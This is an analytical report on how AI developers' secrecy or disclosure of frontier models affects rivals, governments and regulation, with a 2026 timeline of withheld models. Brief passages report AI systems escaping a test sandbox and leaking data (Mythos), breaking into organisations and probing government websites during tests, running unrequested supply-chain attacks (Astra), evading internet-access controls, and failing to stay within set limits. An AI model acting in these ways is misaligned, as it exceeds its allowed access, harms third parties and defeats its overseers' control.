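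He predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that without those breakthroughs Chinese developers would stall when they ran out of new text to train on. He listed reinforcement learning among the likely breakthroughs. But DeepSeek's researchers had published the algorithm behind R1 before his essay appeared. This suggests that a capable rival can sometimes find an important method itself, in which case keeping it secret gains only months.

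*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that portraying AI as a contest for national survival, as Aschenbrenner does, makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. If so, a campaign for secrecy could intensify the race even if no secrets leaked, because other governments would take it as a sign that the technology was worth a crash programme.

Companies might also hide their progress for their own reasons. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, another essay from the same forum, suggests that a company might want its competitors to stop racing and fear that news of an intelligence explosion would make them race harder. It might also fear that its government would shut it down or take it over. In that case, the company would be using secrecy to prevent the alarm effect, which may be the only thing that could slow it down.

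### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 the group published his essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He thought there was a good chance somebody would, before the end of the decade, train AGI, meaning a system at least as good as the best people at every intellectual task. He expected its developer to keep it quiet at first, and guessed at a gap of three to nine months between what insiders had and what the public could see.

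Most of his argument was about safety and power. Only a few company leaders and selected officials would read the reports and make the decisions, and they would have incentives to believe that the risks they had already taken were sound. He pointed out that SpaceX can simulate a rocket launch with well-tested laws of physics, yet its new rockets kept blowing up. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a trained model will have. Involving more outside researchers would therefore improve the chance of finding faults before they did damage.

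Kokotajlo had once thought that announcing milestones on the way to AGI would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he thought they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening even if the American public did not, and noted in a footnote to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He thought Beijing's spies would already have reported most of what a published list of capabilities contained, and that a published safety argument would not help China build anything.

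The Soviet example only partly supports him, because Stalin did little with his spies' reports until the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Similarly, a Chinese leader might do less after reading a secret report about an American model than after seeing the model solve a famous problem in public.

It's also doubtful that rivals always race as hard as they can. Google had a chatbot in 2022 and was in no hurry to release it until ChatGPT came out. By early 2025 the largest companies were holding back less, and even the shock of R1 hardly changed their spending plans. Kokotajlo's claim is more plausible for these companies in 2025 than three years earlier. It is less plausible for governments, which could have spent far more than they did.

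One reader of the essay asked about competition among American companies, since they probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If a company revealed its internal results, other companies and developers of open-weight models might learn which line of research worked. They might also find it easier to raise money, and could train their own models on the outputs of any model they could use. The reader thought the disagreement might be about how much this would speed up competitors.

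A participant who replied in the same discussion conceded that these were good reasons for a company not to disclose on its own, but argued that a rule requiring every company to disclose would be different. The important question would then be whether companies spend more on safety when their competitors are further behind. The participant also suggested that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is going on, so secrecy mainly affects the public, who can dismiss rumours as hype when no credible source confirms them.

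A later commenter pointed out that the companies that take safety most seriously may also guard their secrets best, so a rule requiring openness could hurt them the most. The commenter still accepted that more transparency would probably increase spending on safety. Another reader doubted that a lead of three to nine months would be much of a secret, because everyone knew what AI models needed to do better, such as working on longer tasks and remembering more, and could guess where the leader was ahead. A competitor might learn from such a guess what the leader had improved, but not how or by how much.

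Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose much more than a model's existence. He proposed that they publish their most relevant internal measurements, let employees describe how they used their models, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. A group that large would almost certainly include people with ties to competitors, so rivals would learn nearly as much about a model's abilities from this access as from a public release.

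### What officials cannot see

In August 2025, Acharya and Delaney argued in the AI Frontiers version of *The Hidden AI Frontier* that secrecy left policymakers "flying blind", because they could neither track the abilities of internal models nor check how well companies protected them. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, but it also had an unreleased model that had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. An official who tested GPT-5 would have learned little about the stronger model.

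Hidden models can still be stolen. A country that steals a new internal model can draw level with the leader, which it could not do by stealing a public one. The further internal models are ahead of public ones, the more the thief gains. Acharya and Delaney doubted that companies could stop a determined state. The research organisation RAND has a five-level security scale, whose top level is meant to withstand the world's best attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with the second level. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

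They did not want companies to release everything at once. The time between building a model and releasing it can serve as an "adaptation buffer", when security firms use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get it. But the buffer only works if someone outside the company knows the model exists. They also feared that an accident would eventually alarm the public and lead to crippling rules, as they thought Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had for nuclear power. Such rules would slow the race, but lawmakers would write them in a hurry.

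Governments could at least extrapolate from public models as long as progress was steady. Stix and colleagues argue that automated research could end this. They suppose that better algorithms triple the efficiency of AI training each year, and that an internal model then triples the rate, so that efficiency grows ninefold in a year. To find how long it takes to make a year's worth of ordinary progress, they solve:

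9ᵗ = 3

The answer is half a year. A nine-month gap would hide a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency at the ordinary rate and a 5.2-fold gain at the faster rate. Stix and colleagues also note that this progress might come entirely from software. A government that watched for new data centres or large chip purchases might see no warning.

*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* accepts that such a secret would be hard to keep, because employees talk, foreign spies look, satellites can photograph data centres and investors want to see products. But a company could build the data centres beforehand for its ordinary customers, and they would look much the same from outside when put to secret use. It could also replace many junior researchers with AI systems, whose conversations it can monitor and whose memories it can erase. It would need perhaps $10 billion to $100 billion, which might be affordable,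 since OpenAI had raised $40 billion in March 2025. The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. Many insiders spoke to Mills in 2026, which suggests that companies still depended on people who could leak.

### How pace sets the size of the shock

Time horizons offer one way to estimate how much progress a gap hides. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In August 2025 Acharya and Delaney put GPT-5's horizon at around two hours and estimated that horizons were doubling roughly every seven months. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, both gave a doubling time of about four months, though the institute used a stricter measure that requires success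 80% of the time.

If the horizon doubles every d months and a developer is g months ahead of what the public can see, the hidden model's horizon is longer by a factor of:

2^(g/d)

The results below come from arithmetic rather than measurements of a hidden model. The last column shows what would happen if progress became twice as fast again.

| Internal-public gap | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
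|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

At the pace measured in 2026, Kokotajlo's range of three to nine months therefore means that the hidden model can do tasks 1.7 to 4.8 times as long as the best public model can. If the public model can do a two-hour task, the hidden one can do a task of roughly three and a half to nine and a half hours. At the older pace, the upper figure would have been about five hours.

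People are surprised when a developer stops releasing models for a while and then reveals all its progress at once, or when a leak or an accident reveals it first. A long delay alone does not have this effect. If a developer releases every model exactly nine months late, the public sees the same steady progress as the developer, only later. Ordinary releases also become larger steps as progress speeds up. With a release every six months, each new model's horizon is 1.8 times the last one's if the doubling time is seven months, and 2.8 times if it is four. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* predicted that progress would look smooth inside AI companies and sudden outside them for this reason.

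Other laboratories would usually be less surprised than the public, because they have hidden models of their own. A competitor that was four months behind the leader but assumed the two were level would have underestimated the leader by one doubling at most. The larger factors apply to governments, investors and smaller developers that can judge only by public models. Task length is also an imperfect measure of danger. Doubling the horizon might make little difference to most users, but could let a model complete a cyberattack that it used to fail halfway through.

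Estimates of the gap rest on very few cases. Besides GPT-4, Stix and colleagues cite Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, which OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. But Voice Engine was a specialised tool that OpenAI held back partly for safety work, so it is weak evidence of how long a company would hold back its best general model. Kokotajlo's range was a forecast about a system that did not yet exist.

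### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that discovers a rival's hidden lead might try to destroy that lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on this possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They worried that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might be able to overpower every other state, or might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone.

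They therefore expected states to threaten sabotage against any rival that tried to build superintelligence. A state might begin with covert cyberattacks on training and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. If each side knew that the other could ruin its project, neither would gain much from rushing. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argued that states were already close to it.

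The threat of sabotage works only if states can see each other's projects. A government that thinks it can hide its work has little reason to fear an attack, so it may go ahead. If a government can't see its rival's work, it may attack a harmless data centre by mistake. Even a government that has agreed to hold back may be attacked if it can't prove that it is doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommended transparency into data centres and clear rules about how a conflict would escalate. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* also lists transparency about AI infrastructure among the conditions for keeping the system stable.

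Mistaken attacks are a serious risk because dangerous projects would be rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are attempts to build superintelligence, and that an intelligence agency flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of the other projects. It would flag 45 projects correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. If better information let it flag only 1% of the other projects, about one alarm in six would be false. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever most of what an agency watches is harmless.

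Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they can't photograph a new algorithm, which may matter more. His example was DeepSeek's R1, which seemed to surprise senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. The example is weakened by the fact that DeepSeek had publicly described V3 a month earlier. A company that published nothing would be much harder to follow.

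Arnold also doubted that intelligence agencies could keep up with sudden progress at a dozen or more laboratories. Spying on a project to see how close it is to superintelligence can also yield the secrets needed to get there first, so it may speed up the race it is meant to restrain. To avoid sabotage, a state might spread false reports that it was behind. If each side thinks the other may strike on weak evidence, each has a reason to strike first. This resembles the problem in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a state may attack because it fears a secret build-up.

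In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agreed that poor visibility could lead states to attack too early or by mistake. They argued that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that their proposal offers ways to reduce it, such as inspections and continuing talks about which activities would provoke sabotage. This fairly answers the charge that their plan creates the danger. However, they also expect governments to accept sabotage more readily once they understand the stakes, which could make a mistaken attack more likely in the years before any inspections begin.

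Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections range from months to years. But if a company kept its work secret for three to nine months, as Kokotajlo expected, much of the projected time could pass before a rival learned that the work had begun.

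In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat could still be useful. It could push a state away from the riskiest methods, such as fully automated AI research, and make it spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research. The threat would then slow the race somewhat, even if it failed to stop it.

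This reply also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. If a state took such measures anyway and refused to negotiate, they would see that as confirmation of hostile intentions. Aschenbrenner wanted isolated data centres with military guards, mainly to prevent theft. A rival state could easily mistake those precautions for preparations to race to superintelligence in secret. The two plans are compatible only if a state can protect its weights and methods while letting its rival see roughly what it is doing.

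### Living with uncertainty

Other researchers asked how states could avoid a crisis without a clear view of each other's AI capabilities. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned with RAND, presents a debate over whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the fast, competitive race itself. If ambiguity is the main danger, telling a rival the truth should help even when the truth is unwelcome, but if the race is, the same news could do harm by showing the rival how little time it has.

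In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries about what would happen if the United States or China merely thought the other was on the verge of superintelligence. He proposes restraint on both sides, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. The assurances would need some evidence behind them, since a state on the verge of superintelligence would also want to deny it.

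A strategy of resilience depends less on knowing what a rival has. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It suggests making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If a country expects to survive coming second, it has less reason to panic at rumours of a hidden model. But it would have to believe this before the rumours started, and companies raising money have an incentive to tell investors that the winner will take everything.

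### What the law makes developers report

Several of these writers recommended limited disclosure. Acharya and Delaney wanted the US government to require information about the most capable internal models and to begin its voluntary tests earlier in development. Stix and colleagues suggested that companies describe each system to selected officials before using it internally, possibly in exchange for energy or help with security. They also reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed US and EU laws and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use.

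California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, directly addresses internal use. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

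In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out one way to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. For each of its most powerful models, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's abilities and risks, usually by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report also covers how the company uses the model to develop or test other models.

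| Information | Who receives it | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| California: framework for managing risks | The public | How the company makes decisions, but little about any unreleased model |
| California: summaries of risks from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services | Almost nothing without a leak, since the state's public records law does not apply to them |
| California: reports of critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | Perhaps a general pattern, from yearly reports that name no company |
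| EU: notice that a model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission, within two weeks | Possibly that the model exists, since the Commission must publish a list of such models |
| EU: report on each model | The AI Office | Little beyond any published summary |

Neither system gives officials a full view of the most capable models. The European duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the market, so a model that is never released may largely escape them. In California, companies write the summaries, which by law cover catastrophic risk rather than capability, so a company that considered its new model powerful but safe might have little to report. The summaries can also be out of date. At the pace of progress in 2026, a company's latest model could have a time horizon 1.7 times as long as that of the model described in a three-month-old summary.

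A competitor that obeys the law would learn very little from these reports, so they should neither encourage nor discourage it much. A foreign intelligence service might learn more, because each new recipient is another place to steal documents from. Officials in Sacramento or Brussels could respond to an alarming report, but confidentiality would make it harder for them to win public support for strong measures. Neither law requires companies to report to China's government, which would still have to rely on its spies if it were nervous.

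## Models announced but withheld, 2026

The arguments of 2025 were mostly about a lead that a company might hide completely. In 2026 the leading developers instead announced powerful models, or showed what the models had done, without letting the public use them. Competitors and governments could then learn that a feat was possible without learning how to repeat it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Mythos through a leak. On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported on internal Anthropic documents that described a new class of model as "larger than Opus", then the company's biggest model. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell the next day, although investors had no way to test the new model.

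Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it was too good at finding software flaws for general release. Mythos had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* recounts that the model had also escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a limited version to about a dozen organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

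Anthropic kept its training methods secret, but rivals got two useful clues. The leaked documents showed that Mythos was larger than Opus, and Anthropic said that some of the model's hacking skills came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. A competitor could reasonably conclude that it needed no special research into hacking, only a bigger and better general model, which it was probably already building. Google could learn more because it was both a rival and a Glasswing partner.

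OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement. OpenAI could hardly have trained a large model in that time, or in the four weeks since the leak, although the timing looks like a response. Epoch AI found that between February 2024 and June 2026 the median stay in the lead was about seven weeks, and the lead changed hands 17 times. At that rate, a 16-day period would contain 0.32 changes on average. If the changes came at random, the chance of at least one would be 1 − exp(−0.32), or about 27%. Developers also released many models that didn't take the lead, so a rival's launch within 16 days is weak evidence that the announcement caused it.

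In two weeks OpenAI could still have changed the release date or the terms of access. By the end of May it was giving GPT 5.5 Cyber only to selected organisations, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic, the announcement made it more cautious as well as more ambitious. But OpenAI had begun treating its new models as a high cyber risk in February, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), so it may already have been moving towards restricted access.

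### Alarm and ambition in China

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so most Chinese developers and officials had to rely on the company's description of Mythos. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that translated some reactions, found few vocal doubters. One security researcher said, with deliberate exaggeration, that if Anthropic's technical account was true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. An analyst quoted in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

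China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried most about the list of partners. Mythos had found serious flaws in open-source software and operating systems that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals also use. Glasswing members could see and fix those flaws early, while Chinese firms had to find them on their own and would stay exposed for longer. A country outside Glasswing could therefore see it as a threat, even though Anthropic described it as defensive.

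The complaint is only partly fair, because repairs to open-source software eventually reach everyone. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April with the help of Mythos than in all of 2025, and Chinese users can install those fixes too. But the partners have a head start, and a published repair can show attackers the flaw it fixed. If Anthropic had kept Mythos entirely secret, Chinese analysts would have had less to fear that spring, but Anthropic could not easily have organised the repairs.

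Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, was more worried about the effects on business. It imagined Anthropic charging companies "protection money" to guard them against flaws that only its model could find. It also doubted that Chinese developers would keep catching up, because trailing laboratories could not distil the best models if they were never on sale, and would struggle even to find out how those models solved problems.

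Others saw an opportunity for Chinese security firms, whose customers could not use Mythos. Anthropic reportedly refused a Chinese request for access to the model, which made domestic alternatives more attractive.

In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would match Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. This sounds like the encouragement effect, since Tang named a rival's model as a target. However, Z.ai had sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January and had investors to impress. It was also building stronger models anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* judged that by July Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, performed in the same tier as the most expensive American models. Tang's promise therefore doesn't show that Z.ai spent more or moved faster because of Mythos.

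On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and possibly keeping some from the public. Yet Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that month, apparently without close official scrutiny. Xi Jinping also praised openness in a speech in Shanghai, though he called for stronger defences against misuse.

Four members of ChinaTalk's staff guessed what Beijing would do with the first Chinese model to match Mythos. Three thought it would probably go to ministries and trusted companies first, or that this was at least as likely as an ordinary release. The fourth, Irene Zhang, thought the most likely outcome, at 45%, was that the model would stay inside laboratories and ministries. She pointed out that a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory, because nobody outside China has reliable estimates of the country's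 computing power.

If Zhang is right, China may follow the United States in withholding models, and each government would then know less about the other's best ones. It would be hard to blame this on Mythos alone, because some Chinese companies had begun to keep their best models closed to earn money from them.

### Washington starts to control releases

President Trump had mostly left AI companies alone, partly to preserve the American lead over China. After Mythos, his officials began to intervene before models were released. ChinaTalk quotes a description of the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", meaning that companies now needed government approval in practice. Sources repeatedly told Axios that Mythos had been a wake-up call. By July, officials were debating a new body to vet models, possibly with other countries as members.

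In June, Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict them for nearly three weeks over security concerns. A US official told Axios that the controls had made Anthropic work with the administration. OpenAI then delayed its next model, Sol, after consulting the government, though the delay was officially voluntary.

These cases are examples of the alarm effect, because a visible capability led a reluctant government to hold up releases. But the delays lasted weeks, and Axios describes no limit on training. A company that can't sell a model can still use it to build the next one, so controls on release may widen the gap between internal and public models without slowing the developer much.

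The administration was also considering ways to keep Chinese users away from American models. Anthropic wanted to go further, and in *2028* it called Mythos a reason to act quickly against China through tighter chip controls and measures to stop distillation. It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead and hoped to extend the lead to 12–24 months. It argued that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also thought that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage.

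The argument about close races resembles the models in which a leader takes more care when its rival is far behind. But trying to widen the gap is also a way of racing, and it gives China more reason to build its own chips. Anthropic replied that Beijing had started spending heavily on chips years before the export controls. It also cited an analysis projecting that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the projection is right, China probably could not close the gap quickly. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, so its advice deserves some caution.

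### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

On 7 August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in its safety framework, for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Outsiders therefore knew the model's name and roughly why it might be dangerous, but could not try it.

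On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed Astra was at the Critical level. Two days later it began to release a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers got the full abilities. The public release began less than four weeks after the warning.

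Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Like GPT-5.5 in April, it came too soon after a rival's announcement to have been built in response. The day before the launch, Anthropic had said that it was pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, which is a more obvious reason for the pause than Astra. It is therefore hard to find any sign that OpenAI's warning slowed other developers or sped them up.

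The public learned more from outside testing than from OpenAI's first warning. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an early version of Astra with its hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for the older Sol, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attack tampered with software that other organisations rely on. A rival could judge Astra's strength from these figures but would learn almost nothing about how to build it.

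The same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set. Rivals learned that OpenAI had a newer model with a serious fault. Knowing about the fault may have been more useful to them than knowing the model existed, since a company training a similar model would know what to test for.

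OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 but kept working on its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in mid-November. Its customers therefore waited perhaps six weeks longer for an improvement. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the news about GPT-6.1, but initially restricted access to it. Neither company's release dates suggest that a rival rushed to exploit OpenAI's delay, though two days is far too short for such a response to appear.

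### Mathematics from an unreleased model

In September OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had made progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts that the model had written. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, both related to famous unsolved problems.

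Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can check such a proof without trusting OpenAI, so it is a much more credible signal of feasibility than a self-reported benchmark score. Like the working prototype in Kocourek's patent race, it proves success without revealing the method. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

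Rivals still could not tell how the model worked, how many problems it had failed to solve, or how much computing power each proof had used. The last two affect whether the achievement is worth copying. The successful proofs would look the same whether the laboratory had solved one problem in ten with a lot of computing power or nearly all of them with little.

The news probably did little to encourage Anthropic, which already had strong unreleased models of its own and so had less reason to doubt that such work was possible. A smaller developer or a government without its own frontier model could have learned more. The mathematics may have been a greater intellectual achievement than anything Mythos had done, but no government seems to have taken any clear measure in response, probably because a proof doesn't threaten banks or power grids.

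### How long withholding keeps a lead

The best measure of how quickly followers catch up is Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open-weight models. How soon they catch up with a withheld model depends on when those four months begin.

If followers mainly need to know that a feat is possible, and can then repeat it through their own research, the four months for Mythos would begin with the announcement on 7 April and end in early August. If they instead need to use a model and train on its answers, the four months would begin in June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, and end in early October. By this rough calculation, the nine-week delay between the announcement and the launch would have extended Anthropic's lead over open-weight developers by nine weeks at most.

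The Chinese evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. In July, a little over three months after the announcement, ChinaTalk thought Kimi K3 was getting close to Mythos. Tang's promise allowed Z.ai almost nine months. Founder Park expected trailing laboratories to suffer badly once they could no longer distil the best models, and Anthropic also claims that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. But throughout this period Anthropic sold many other strong models that laboratories could learn from. In addition, the four-month average covers general ability, while Mythos was exceptional at one kind of task.

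Withholding a model does much less to slow other leading developers, which have their own unreleased models and don't need to copy anyone's answers. Nine weeks is longer than the median lead, so a competitor may overtake a developer that keeps a model from customers for that long before the developer earns anything from it. This gives companies a commercial reason to keep delays short, or to charge selected customers a high price in the meantime. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members $125 per million output tokens once they had used up $100 million in free credits.

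### Calls to slow down

In July, employees of AI companies issued a warning letter. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help build their own successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally.

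Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

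Embedded evaluators are a form of limited disclosure. They could reduce miscalculation, because competitors would no longer have to guess from rumours, but they would not slow anyone down by themselves. Coordinating the pace would slow companies down, but it requires agreement between them, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had agreed to a limit by the time Pachocki proposed one in November.

In late September Trump said that the United States was not going to slow down, and vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which had no legal force. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also said that "we have to watch it". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told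 Fox News he would accept reasonable rules, but not any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

On 22 November, the day OpenAI published its internal scores, Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly more capable AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. The people closest to the unreleased models had become more willing to ask for restraint, but their companies kept releasing new models.

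### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September the United States and China included a dialogue on AI in their regular trade consultations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. On 25 September, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. China published nearly the same text a day later, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference was that the American version called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

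In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He also expected the governments to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help each side judge its own models better without requiring either to reveal what those models could do.

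Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI act alone in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had proposed working together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

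The exchange due by November therefore took place between the two presidents. The governments had also confirmed a separate session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is not clear from public reports whether that session went ahead.

The competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The restrictions followed a scandal over alleged chip smuggling and the Nvidia chief's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, so they are poor evidence that the department was reacting to any particular model. Bessent said that American laboratories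 had to stay ahead, and Trump told reporters, "whoever wins SI wins."

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he also calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. If he is right about Trump, a visible lead can help start talks by reassuring the country that is ahead. The country that is behind may be suspicious of an agreement that preserves that lead, as Stalin was of the American plan for atomic control.

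The incident channel addresses a narrower danger. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure by accident. A direct line could help prevent that miscalculation if officials trust it. But Stephen Wu, an investor, points out that the governments still have to define an incident and decide who answers at each end. A channel for reporting accidents also wouldn't reveal a hidden model that works as intended, so it would do little to correct mistaken beliefs about a rival's strength.

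### Capability or accidents

It is difficult to attribute these responses to announced capabilities because the year's accidents may also have prompted them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test between 11 and 13 July. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at the end of July, and OpenAI admitted in September that its agents had probed government websites.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What had become visible beforehand | Effect on the pace of AI |
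|---|---|---|---|
| June | The US government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mostly capability | Nearly three weeks' delay in access |
| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible danger | Two weeks, and slightly longer for its largest planned run |
| August | Anthropic pauses some riskier training | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks for the affected training |
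| September | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and two companies promise to admit evaluators | Both, along with capabilities known inside the companies | No clear delay |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | An agent had evaded controls on its internet access | A pause of uncertain length |
| September | The US and China agree on an incident channel | Both | None |

Developers interrupted training mainly after accidents. Announced capabilities led to limits on who could use a model, which companies accept more easily because they can keep working. Accidents also have victims and may have legal consequences. The US Senate opened an inquiry into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but an announced mathematical proof does not prompt one.

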